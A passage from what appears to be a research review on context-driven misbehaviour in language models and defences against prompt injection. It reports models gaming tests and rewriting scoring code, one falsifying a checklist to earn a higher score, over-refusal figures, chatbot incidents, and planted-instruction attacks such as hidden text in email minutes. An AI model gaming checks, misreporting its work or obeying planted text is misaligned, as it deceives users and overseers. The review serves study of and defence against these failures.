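The jump to 855 probably exaggerates the harm from ordinary training. A program counted only if it passed all the correct tests available during the task, so a model that wrote better programs had more chances to add to the count. Relative to the first program, accuracy fell by 10.3 per cent over eight rounds in the original Qwen model and by 11.8 per cent after training, a much smaller difference. On a separate benchmark with correct tests, training on wrong tests lowered Qwen's final accuracy slightly, from 38.0 to 37.4 per cent, but raised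 R1-Distill 8B's from 31.2 to 32.3 per cent.

### Adding the missing constraints

LCO, the method Wan and colleagues propose, needs no further training. The model first writes three to five safety rules for the task. It then generates several candidate answers or actions, combines the better ones and alters the worse ones. Another model chooses a result that balances safety with success, and the agent stops if every candidate breaks the rules.

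Wan and colleagues compared LCO with two simpler defences. Self-Defense has the model check its own output, and Goal Priority tells it to put safety before the task. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of series of rewritten posts that tended to become more toxic, and the second is the percentage of tool tasks with unsafe behaviour.

| Model | No defence | Self-Defense | Goal Priority | LCO |
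|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5 / 31.7 | 58.8 / 9.9 | 42.1 / 7.0 | 46.2 / 7.0 |
| GPT-4 | 76.0 / 22.2 | 74.5 / 7.0 | 70.0 / 16.2 | 36.7 / 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8 / 21.5 | 60.0 / 16.7 | 35.0 / 17.4 | 42.9 / 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.0 / 33.1 | 57.9 / 9.8 | 70.0 / 14.6 | 52.6 / 6.3 |

Random variation would make about half of the series look more toxic over time, so a rate near 50 per cent means the upward trend has largely gone. LCO brought the rate close to that level in all four models, although the much simpler Goal Priority did better on toxicity in two of them. Self-Defense made the agents less useful, lowering GPT-4's helpfulness rating on the tool tasks from 7.57 to 4.17, compared with 7.28 under LCO.

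LCO selects posts partly by an automatic toxicity score, so the fall in toxicity is unsurprising. The figures for unsafe behaviour are less certain, since the paper gives the rate for GPT-4 with LCO as 7.0 per cent in one place and 0.7 per cent in another. LCO also needs many more model calls, averaging 24.4 per task with three initial candidates, compared with 4.6 without LCO. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

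### What remains when the context ends

Reward hacking that a model learns in training stays in its weights. Training can also find more loopholes than feedback in the context does. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared the two in simulations of 32 real regulations, without the amendments that had closed known loopholes. With the same number of attempts, a Qwen model found 61.3 per cent of these loopholes through reinforcement learning and 42.8 per cent through repeated prompting, where its weights were fixed and the context listed the loopholes already closed. Independent attempts without feedback found 53.8 per cent, so the growing context may have narrowed the search here. In a set of fictional regulations, reinforcement learning had almost no advantage over repeated prompting (52.1 against 50.9 per cent).

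With fixed weights, the effect outlasts the context only if someone stores the result. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a deployed system that revised a saved prompt to satisfy a judge model. One revision raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by imitating the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. A saved prompt affects every later input, although people can read it and restore an earlier version.

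Developers may also train a model on outputs it found through feedback. McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on its highest-scoring attempts in a series of increasingly serious tasks. When they had collected those attempts with reflection, the fine-tuned model occasionally rewrote its scoring code in two of three runs, even though it now had only one attempt and no reflection. It never did this when they had collected the attempts without reflection. The experiments were small, but they show one way a strategy from one context can enter the weights.

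### Whether this is only obedience

An agent that writes rude posts when told to maximise engagement is arguably doing its job. If so, the fault lies with the person who didn't ask for courtesy, and "hacking" is a misleading name for following a badly stated goal. Wan and colleagues' results partly support this objection. When GPT-4 wrote safety rules before it began, which added the missing requirements to the prompt, the share of series that became more toxic fell from 76.0 to 41.7 per cent, even without the rest of LCO.

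The objection applies less well to the other experiments. The essay author, the judge and the human readers all had the same criteria, yet the judge's scores diverged from the human ones. In the programming experiment, the problem statements were correct, and the models had often solved the problems before they changed their programs. A rule that makes 0 a prime number contradicts the task, and a careful programmer would question the test that prompted it, even if it is sometimes reasonable to treat a failed test as a correction from the client.

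The falsified checklist is even harder to describe as obedience, because it deceives the user who gave the instructions. GPT-4o mini never falsified the list in 10,000 single attempts at the same task. It falsified the list only after feedback showed that an honest report earned a low score, and doing so meant putting the score above the user's request.

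## Reports from deployed chatbots and agents

Most evidence on drift and feedback comes from tasks that researchers designed, but companies that run public chatbots have also blamed accumulated or surrounding text for bad behaviour. These companies can read conversations that outsiders can't, and they know what instructions the model had.

### Bing in long sessions

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Within days, users were sharing hostile and emotional replies from the chatbot. Prakash (2023) reported that it told one user it felt "betrayed and angry" when it learned that the user was a journalist. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* describes a conversation in which it told a married user that the user and their spouse did not love each other. In another, it insisted that the year was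 still 2022 and accused the user who corrected it of being rude.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, acknowledged that Bing could become repetitive or adopt the wrong tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft thought a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also tended to match the tone of the questions, as the Bayesian account predicts, so a user could provoke it into a style Microsoft had not intended.

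Microsoft soon limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After 5 turns, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the context. Users complained, and Microsoft began to raise the limits. It said it had introduced them in response to a handful of cases that internal testing would not usually find. By 8 March, according to Digital Trends, the limits were 10 turns per session and 120 per day.

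A five-turn limit rules out sessions of 15 questions, so it would prevent the reported problem whatever its cause inside the model. Microsoft did not publish the rate of bad replies at different session lengths, before or after the change. It credited engineering progress when it raised the limits in March, so the product had also changed by then. The mistake about the year may have been unrelated to session length, because a model trained on older text could make it in its first reply.

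### Grok and the tone of a thread

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted several antisemitic comments (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025). When a user calls on Grok in the middle of a thread, its context includes what other people have posted there.

xAI traced the behaviour to three lines in Grok's instructions, in an explanation that Willison (2025) reproduces. One line described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reply like a human and be engaging. The remaining line read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in order to engage users, and to reinforce hate speech that was already in the thread. xAI singled out the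 instruction about tone, which had made Grok put matching the earlier posts ahead of responding responsibly or refusing.

xAI says it identified the lines through ablations, which here means removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour changes. That is better evidence than Microsoft offered, because it involves running the model again with something taken out. However, xAI gave no figures, and it described tests of the instructions, not of the posts.

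The explanation closely matches what Liu and colleagues found about continuation framing in experiments. A log of reckless answers had little effect on Gemini until the prompt also asked it to continue in the same style, and that request had no effect when the text was safe. If Grok worked the same way, the tone instruction would have been harmless in a thread about gardening, and the extremist posts would have had much less effect without the instruction. The instruction told Grok to reflect whatever it found, so the instruction's effect depended on what people had posted on X, and Grok could produce extremist replies without xAI asking for them.

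The match is not exact. In the laboratory the user made the request, whereas xAI put it in the operator's instructions, which normally have more authority. The line about offending people could also have made Grok's posts more extreme in any thread, and some users were asking for offensive replies. A later model, Grok 4.1, largely resisted harmful text in tool results, but xAI did not say in its explanation which role tag the posts in the thread had, so it is unclear whether that model would have resisted them.

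According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, the faulty code was live for 16 hours before xAI removed it and reworked the system. xAI had also announced that it was blocking hate speech in Grok's posts before they were published, so if the extremist posts stopped, either change could be the reason. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that Grok, once back on X, posted replies rejecting calls for the return of "MechaHitler" and replied to a user that a bug had made it "an unwitting echo for extremist posts". That single reply is weak evidence that the repair worked, because a model can repeat its developer's explanation and still be just as likely to echo the next thread.

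### ChatGPT in long conversations

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls 'Degrade,' As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reports that Matt and Maria Raine, a California couple, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. On 26 August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, the model correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions their intent, but after many messages gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The statement describes a general weakness and makes no finding about the Raine case.

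The word "degrade" is slightly misleading, because the training stays intact and only its influence on the answer weakens.

OpenAI then announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch happens message by message, so a different model may read the same history and write the next reply. OpenAI also retrained its default model. In October, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a new test made up of long conversations in which a model was especially likely to fail. OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained over 95 per cent reliable in these conversations.

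By OpenAI's own measure, the changes worked. The retrained model also raised the share of acceptable answers from 77 to 91 per cent on a general set of more than 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm. Some of the gain in long conversations may therefore come from handling the subject better at any length.

A further update, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90.

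Context can protect users as well as endanger them. In this update, OpenAI trained the model to recognise when earlier signs of distress make an otherwise ordinary question alarming. If those signs appeared in a previous conversation, ChatGPT can use a short "safety summary" written by another model. Clearing the context, as Microsoft did with Bing, would remove this information. But the summaries, which averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, can contain errors that could affect later conversations.

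### Why length is hard to blame

People who talk to a chatbot for hours may be more distressed, more persistent or more determined to provoke it than people who ask it one question. If bad replies are more common late in long conversations, the cause could be what these users ask rather than the accumulated text.

Long conversations, like long tasks, also give a model more chances to fail. If each reply had a 1 per cent chance of being bad regardless of the context, 5 per cent of conversations with 5 replies would contain at least one bad reply, compared with 63 per cent of those with 100.

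A company could distinguish between these explanations by giving the same model the last message before a bad reply many times, with and without the earlier conversation. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI reported such a comparison. All three companies were responding to bad publicity, so their accounts leave out cases that nobody noticed. A company may also prefer to blame a long session or a few lines of instructions rather than the model it sells.

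The reports are better evidence of scale. Microsoft found that about 1 per cent of Bing chats had 50 or more messages. OpenAI estimates that in a given week 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A weakness that appears only in such conversations can affect many people, yet a test of typical conversations might miss it.

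### Simulated conversations in system cards

Developers now test for this before release and publish the results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1, experts wrote descriptions of users with harmful aims or in distress, and an older Claude model played these users over many turns. A conversation passed only if Claude Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout. Anthropic ran the tests both without a system prompt, as a developer might use the model, and with the system prompt from its own app.

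| Subject | Conversations passed, no system prompt | Conversations passed, with the app's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Child safety | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Election integrity | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |

Even without a system prompt, 99.3 per cent of the model's answers to single messages about suicide and self-harm were harmless. The conversations were judged by a stricter standard and gave the model many chances to fail, so the drop to 60 per cent does not measure the effect of length. More direct evidence comes from Anthropic's reviewers, who read the conversations and found that the model "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn", although they did not find this pervasive.

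The two columns come closer to a proper experiment because the weights were the same in both and Anthropic left out its other production safeguards. The system prompt is therefore the most likely reason for the difference. Its instructions, which stay at the start of the context, apparently prevented most of the failures that a simulated user could otherwise cause on suicide and self-harm, but made no clear difference on elections.

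OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports improvements over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI measures the percentage of messages that are acceptable, while Anthropic grades whole conversations. A conversation with 19 good replies and one dangerous one would score 95 per cent on OpenAI's measure and fail on Anthropic's, so the two companies' figures aren't comparable.

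### Instructions planted where agents browse

The same system cards report tests of agents that read text from strangers. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and a simulated message board with posts that encouraged them to reveal private information or approve improper access. The posts were the same for both models tested. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of runs and followed the posts' instructions in 52 per cent. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27 per cent and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to bring out this behaviour, so 52 per cent is not an estimate of how often agents follow such instructions in normal use.

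Anthropic tested browser agents in 110 environments, with ten attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64 per cent) against Fable 5.1 succeeded. None succeeded against the product's strongest protection, which scans what the agent reads for planted instructions and blocks dangerous actions.

An older Claude model was involved in 21 of the 29 successes. The software passes a request to this model when a filter detects sensitive material on biology or cybersecurity, which happened in about 16 per cent of attempts. The success rate was about 12 per cent in those attempts and 0.9 per cent when Fable 5.1 handled the attempt alone. The filter also selects certain kinds of task, so differences between the tasks may explain some of that gap.

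Testers had developed the browser attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks tailored to the target model can succeed much more often. In a separate test on programming tasks, the security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios it then used for the evaluation. Of the attacker's attempts against Fable 5.1, 56.9 per cent succeeded without the scanner for planted instructions and 12.8 per cent with it. Without the scanner, every success again came through an older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

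## Whether resisting untrusted text costs useful in-context learning

A model that ignored all untrusted text would resist every planted instruction, but it would be nearly useless as an agent, because much of what an agent needs to know about a task is in text that strangers wrote. If a model learns from helpful and hostile examples through the same circuits, training it to resist the hostile ones may also make it worse at learning from the helpful ones.

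### A useful format and a hidden instruction

A programming agent that joins an open-source project should follow the existing files' conventions for variable names and comments, although anyone may have written those files. A model adding a row to a spreadsheet may have to work out that brackets mean negative numbers and that dates start with the day. Both are in-context learning from untrusted text, because the context changes how the model writes without anyone stating the rule.

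Suppose the secretary of a club gives a model last month's minutes, which arrived by email, and asks it to write up today's meeting in the same format. Each item in the old minutes gives a decision, the person responsible and a deadline. Hidden white text at the bottom tells the model to send all future minutes to an outside address. The model should follow the format of the old minutes but ignore the hidden instruction.

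Training a model to resist untrusted text might also weaken useful in-context learning, because the two may share a mechanism. Anil and colleagues' experiments offer weak evidence of this, since harmful and harmless examples produced curves of the same shape. It can also be hard to tell hostile text from useful text. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a product review that tells the reader to ignore the other reviews and call the product terrible. A model translating the review should include that sentence, but a model summarising the reviews should not obey it. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that some tasks even require a model to follow outside instructions, such as the steps for installing a program.

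A model may be able to resist untrusted text without losing useful in-context learning if it can use the information in the text without copying the behaviour. When a system message described some material as untrusted evidence, Gemini could still report a code from it without continuing the behaviour it contained. A model with this ability could read the white text and mention it to the secretary without otherwise acting on it.

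Copying a layout means imitating the text, which is acceptable here because the secretary asked for it, but the model has to imitate only what the request covers. The white text is easy to exclude, but it is harder to avoid copying a habit in the writing. If every item in the old minutes ends with "approved by the treasurer", a model that copies the phrase may record approvals that never happened, even though the document contains no instructions.

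### Changing the slope of many-shot jailbreaking

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tested whether a model can become resistant to bad examples and still learn from good ones in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a context window of 8,192 tokens and tried two defences. The first was input sanitisation, in which the surrounding software removes real role tags from the user's text, so an attacker has to mark the turns of a fake conversation with invented tags. The second was fine-tuning on about 4,000 training examples. Many were attacks that contained 8 to 65 examples of bad behaviour, and each attack was followed by a proper refusal or a polite answer. Half of the attacks used invented tags. The researchers also included ordinary conversations and some number puzzles to preserve in-context learning.

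On logarithmic axes, the power law for many-shot jailbreaking is a line with slope −α and intercept log C. In Anil and colleagues' experiments, ordinary safety training changed only the intercept. The table shows the slopes that Ackerman and Panickssery measured. When the slope is zero, further examples do not help the attacker, and when it is above zero, they make the unwanted answer less likely.

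| Unwanted behaviour | Sanitisation only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, second set | −0.003 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Harmful requests, third set | −0.007 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Adding fine-tuning to sanitisation changed the intercepts by at most 0.05, so its main effect was on the slope. When the context contained 48 examples of insults, two AI judges rated 3 and 4 per cent of the original model's replies as appropriate, compared with 97 and 100 per cent of the fine-tuned model's. Ackerman and Panickssery believe the invented tags in their training data explain why they succeeded where Anil and colleagues had not. A model fine-tuned without those tags did not generalise beyond its training set.

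On the first set of harmful requests, the slope stayed negative. The researchers estimate that the attack would start to work at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times their model's context window but a small part of a modern one, so for these requests the defence may only have delayed the attack.

The researchers tested in-context learning by giving the model sequences of ones and zeros, each followed by "odd" or "even", without explaining the rule. With anywhere from 1 to 64 examples, the fine-tuned model learned the task as well as the original did. It also refused fewer harmless requests that looked harmful, and it scored 7.73 out of 10 on a standard conversation test, compared with 7.85 before fine-tuning, a difference within the margin of error. It did clearly worse only in long, harmless conversations, where judges preferred the original model's reply in 52 to 59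 per cent of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 18 to 23 per cent. The fine-tuned model wrote fewer lists and explanations, and the researchers suspect that more varied training conversations would fix this.

These results count against the strongest version of the dilemma, since training flattened the curve for bad behaviour and left learning from harmless examples intact. But the researchers had included similar puzzles in the training data to protect that ability, and their experiment did not involve retrieved documents or tool results.

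Ackerman and Panickssery also tried a cruder intervention, activation steering, adding vectors meant to help the model distinguish the user's text from its own. At every layer and strength they tested, the vectors either had no effect on the attack or disrupted ordinary in-context processing along with it. More selective steering, such as activation capping, may do better.

Weakening in-context learning would also remove a defence against prompt injections. Developers can put examples of these attacks in the context, together with the responses they want from the model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that such examples worked much better at the end of the conversation than at the start.

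### The same attack in different wrappers

A model that resists an attack in a user's message may not resist the same attack in a document. In *TRACER*, Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solve school mathematics problems, then showed it an attack and asked again. The attack was a false chain of reasoning, a wrong answer presented as verified, or an instruction to disregard the earlier reasoning. It succeeded if the model changed a right answer to a wrong one.

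Six versions of the model were trained only on attacks in follow-up messages. On average, attacks on these versions succeeded 18 per cent of the time in follow-up messages and 53 per cent of the time when the same text appeared as a retrieved document. The document wrapper may have made the text look more authoritative, but it also changed the text's formatting and position, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

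Mishra and colleagues' training method, TRACER, presents attacks in the wrappers the model will meet in use. It rewards the model for keeping a right answer when the new evidence is invalid and for correcting a wrong one when the evidence is valid. In the first case, it also penalises the model for abandoning key steps in its original reasoning. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded after training with different wrappers.

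| Wrappers in training | Follow-up message | Retrieved document | Tool output | Message from another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.4 | 65.5 | 59.4 | 46.5 |
| Documents | 14.5 | 6.1 | 25.7 | 26.5 |
| Tool outputs | 20.0 | 20.2 | 15.0 | 15.8 |
| Documents and tool outputs | 11.3 | 5.2 | 21.7 | 17.5 |

Mishra and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between depth and breadth. Training on documents gave the best protection for documents, while training on tool outputs gave more even protection. The average attack success rate over the four wrappers was almost the same for both, at about 18 per cent. Training on both lowered the average to 13.9 per cent. A model with 7 billion weights, trained only on documents, reached 9.4 per cent after one pass through the training data, but two further passes made its average slightly worse. Attacks written with the defence in mind still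 succeeded 23.8 per cent of the time against the smaller model trained on documents.

A model can solve a mathematics problem without any document, so it could do well here by ignoring everything it retrieves. Mishra and colleagues therefore put useful evidence and an attack into the same document, tool output or agent message. Accuracy with the evidence was 81 to 83 per cent. Adding the attack turned 13.8 to 17.5 per cent of the trained model's right answers into wrong ones, compared with 46.3 to 58.1 per cent for the untrained model.

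This result is the closest to the secretary's problem, and it shows that a model can use a document and mostly resist an attack in it. However, the document supplied facts, whereas the old minutes supply a format. The paper gives only one accuracy figure per wrapper, with no separate figure for the untrained model, so it is unclear whether training made the model worse at using evidence.

### The cost of ranking instructions

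OpenAI trains its models to follow its ranking of message sources, which it calls the instruction hierarchy. A model can overgeneralize from this training and refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. For example, it may refuse to reveal any password, even one that the system message describes as public.

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on simple tasks with conflicting instructions. For example, a rule might forbid the model from using a certain word while a user tries to get the model to say it. Another model rewrote the attacks throughout training to keep them difficult. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure. Higher is better for every measure in the table.

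| Measure | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the higher-ranked instruction, average of 16 tests | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Resisting prompt injections in OpenAI's fixed test | 44 | 100 |
| Avoiding over-refusal, tasks like those in training | 79 | 100 |
| Avoiding over-refusal, tasks from another dataset | 91 | 90 |
| Difficult science questions | 83 | 83 |
| Chat replies preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71 | 66 |

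A separate score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The decline in performance was therefore small and mostly in chat quality, as in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment. Human attackers, who could revise their attempts and earned a bonus for success, still succeeded against the trained model on 11.7 per cent of tasks, down from 36.2 per cent.

Guo and colleagues also trained a version without the tasks that penalise over-refusal. Its robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7 per cent, but its average score for avoiding over-refusal fell from 95.0 to 83.1 per cent, and its helpfulness on sensitive requests fell from 77.3 to 61.3 per cent. A developer who measured only robustness would have chosen this less useful model.

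Ranking instructions doesn't by itself settle what the model should do with the old minutes. In Guo and colleagues' formal definition, a model follows a lower-ranked instruction whenever it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. Read literally, this definition allows the model to send the minutes to the outside address, because nothing in the secretary's request forbids it. The model also has to know that a document can't give it new tasks.

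### When a defence breaks few-shot prompting

SecAlign, a defence from 2025, uses preference training to teach a model to answer the user's instruction instead of one planted in the data. Shilov and colleagues tested how Llama 3.3 70B performed after this training on school mathematics problems, with and without worked examples, and compared SecAlign with their own method, Heads of Security. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

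| Model | No examples | One example | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.0 | 93.7 | 95.7 |
| With SecAlign | 92.2 | 2.0 | 68.0 |
| With Heads of Security | 92.9 | 93.2 | 95.7 |

When the prompt included examples, the SecAlign model often answered one of them instead of the final question. A developer who tested it only without examples would have missed this. Its training conversations had a single turn, with one genuine instruction and one planted in the data, so it may have learned to treat any further question as an attack. This seriously impairs useful in-context learning, but Shilov and colleagues think more varied training data might reduce the problem.

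Heads of Security leaves the model's weights alone and adds a gate to each attention head. The software labels every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template, and the gate multiplies the head's attention to each kind of token:

aᵢⱼ = s·exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / (the sum of the same expression over all visible positions)

where s is a learned number between 0 and 1 that depends on the labels of tokens i and j. Llama 3.3 70B needs only 46,080 such numbers, while SecAlign trains 349 million. The best attacks from a model trained to write them succeeded 99 per cent of the time against the original Llama, 82 per cent with SecAlign and 1 per cent with Heads of Security. Attackers with access to the weights did better. On gpt-oss-20b, they needed about three times as much computation to break the gated model half the time, but with enough computation they succeeded in 90 of 100 cases on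 one benchmark.

The good few-shot scores are weak evidence of how well the model learns from untrusted text, because Shilov and colleagues marked all the examples as trusted. If every token has the same label, s cancels out in the division and the model behaves exactly as before, so the method was almost bound to preserve these scores. When a document is untrusted, most heads attend to it less, which could weaken the influence of its format as well as its instructions. On agent tasks without attacks, Llama's completion rate with the gates rose from 53.7 to 58.5 per cent on one benchmark but fell from 33.7 to 18.3 per cent on another.

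### Processing text or dropping it

A model can resist a planted instruction by treating it as data or by ignoring it entirely, and most security tests count both as success. Hermon and colleagues built SecFid, a set of 1,168 examples that distinguishes the two. In one example, the task is to list the universities in a document, and someone has inserted the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that follows the inserted text answers "California". A model that treats the question as data includes Stanford in the list, while one that ignores the question entirely leaves Stanford out.

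Security is the share of cases in which the model does not obey the planted text, and fidelity is the share in which it does not omit that text. Llama 3.3 70B had a security of 47.8 per cent and a fidelity of 96.5 per cent. With SecAlign, its security rose to 99.3 per cent and its fidelity fell to 71.0 per cent. None of the 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning level did very well on both measures.

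However, the fidelity score exaggerates the loss, because a model that answers the planted question also gets credit for not dropping it. SecAlign raised the share of cases in which Llama 3.3 70B processed the text as data from 57.1 to 70.1 per cent. Other defences relied more on dropping text. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) proposes adding a few specially trained vectors to the start of the input. In Hermon and colleagues' tests, these vectors raised the share of planted texts that Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 7.7 to 53.7 per cent.

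Further training recovered much of the lost fidelity. Hermon and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with SecAlign and trained it to favour processing planted text over dropping it, and to favour obeying it least. On document editing, which was not in this training, the share of planted texts that the model dropped fell from 53.5 to 16.8 per cent, and the share it obeyed fell from 1.1 to 0.7 per cent. This is good evidence that much of the loss came from training that never rewarded models for keeping the text, although nobody adapted the attacks to the new model.

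Even a well-trained model will sometimes be unsure whether a passage is safe. If α is now the probability that keeping the passage is unsafe, and the only choice is to keep it or drop it, Hermon and colleagues show that dropping it is better when

α > cost of losing harmless text / (cost of losing harmless text + cost of obeying an attack)

For a translator, losing a genuine sentence might be nine times as bad as obeying a planted one, so it should drop a passage only if the chance that it is unsafe is above 90 per cent. For an agent that makes payments, obeying a planted sentence might be nine times as bad as losing a genuine one, which lowers the threshold to 10 per cent. The translator should then keep a passage with a 30 per cent chance of being unsafe, and the payment agent should drop it. Some loss is therefore unavoidable in doubtful cases, and its size depends on how often they arise.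 If a model can keep the passage without following any instructions in it, that is better than either obeying the passage or dropping it.

### Training how much a model relies on context

How readily a model learns from its context is partly a result of its training data. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, study an ideal Bayesian predictor that has to identify a task from T examples. They prove an upper limit on its average error, whose main term is proportional to

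ln(1/π) / T

where π is the probability that pretraining gave to the task. By this term, a task with a prior probability of one in a million takes twice as many examples as one with a prior of one in a thousand, since ln(1,000,000) is twice ln(1,000).

Pretraining data with a heavy tail, meaning a larger share of very unusual tasks, therefore helps a model learn such tasks from context, but the model needs more pretraining tasks to generalise well. When Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on linear regression, heavy tails helped with tasks far from the typical ones, but the advantage disappeared when there were few pretraining tasks. The formula applies equally to tasks a user wants and tasks an attacker wants. On this account, data that makes a model quicker to pick up unusual formats could also make it quicker to pick up unusual bad behaviour.

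Fine-tuning can make a model more selective in how it relies on context. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights on translation and on turning questions into database queries or other formal commands. Each training prompt contained up to five worked examples, and the researchers varied how closely these resembled the question.

With randomly chosen examples, the models gradually stopped using the context. Even when a test prompt contained a close match, they gained little from it and did worse than models fine-tuned without examples. With only the most similar examples, they used close matches well but tended to do worse when there were none. They were also more likely to copy an answer from the context whether or not it belonged to a similar question.

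The best results came from training on a mixture of prompts with random examples, prompts with similar examples, and prompts with one similar example among random ones. The researchers also added paraphrases of the question, with the right answer, to some prompts. Models trained this way used relevant examples, ignored irrelevant ones, and still did well when nothing in the context helped.

This suggests that a model doesn't have to trust everything in its context equally. Malu and colleagues trained models to respond to relevance, and developers might similarly train a model to ignore a document's instructions but copy its format when the user asks. None of the examples in their study were hostile, so it is unknown whether such training would withstand an attacker.

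### What the tests leave out

None of these tests measures whether a model can learn a style or format from untrusted text while resisting instructions in it.

| Test | What the model takes from the context | Status of that text |
|---|---|---|
| Ackerman and Panickssery's number puzzles | A rule | Part of an ordinary prompt |
| Shilov and colleagues' few-shot questions | The task and the form of the answer | Marked as trusted |
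| TRACER's mixed evidence | Facts | Untrusted, with an attack |
| SecFid | Content to keep, list or count | Untrusted, with a planted question |

The old minutes could serve as such a test. Researchers could give them to a model before and after it learns a defence, as trusted and as untrusted text, with and without the hidden instruction. They would score the layout of the new minutes separately from whether the model sent them to the outside address. The versions without an attack are essential because they show whether the defence makes the model copy the layout less often from a harmless untrusted document, which would be a loss of useful in-context learning. Some versions should also contain a habit that the model ought not to copy, such as the treasurer's approval, since a defence that detects only instructions would miss it.
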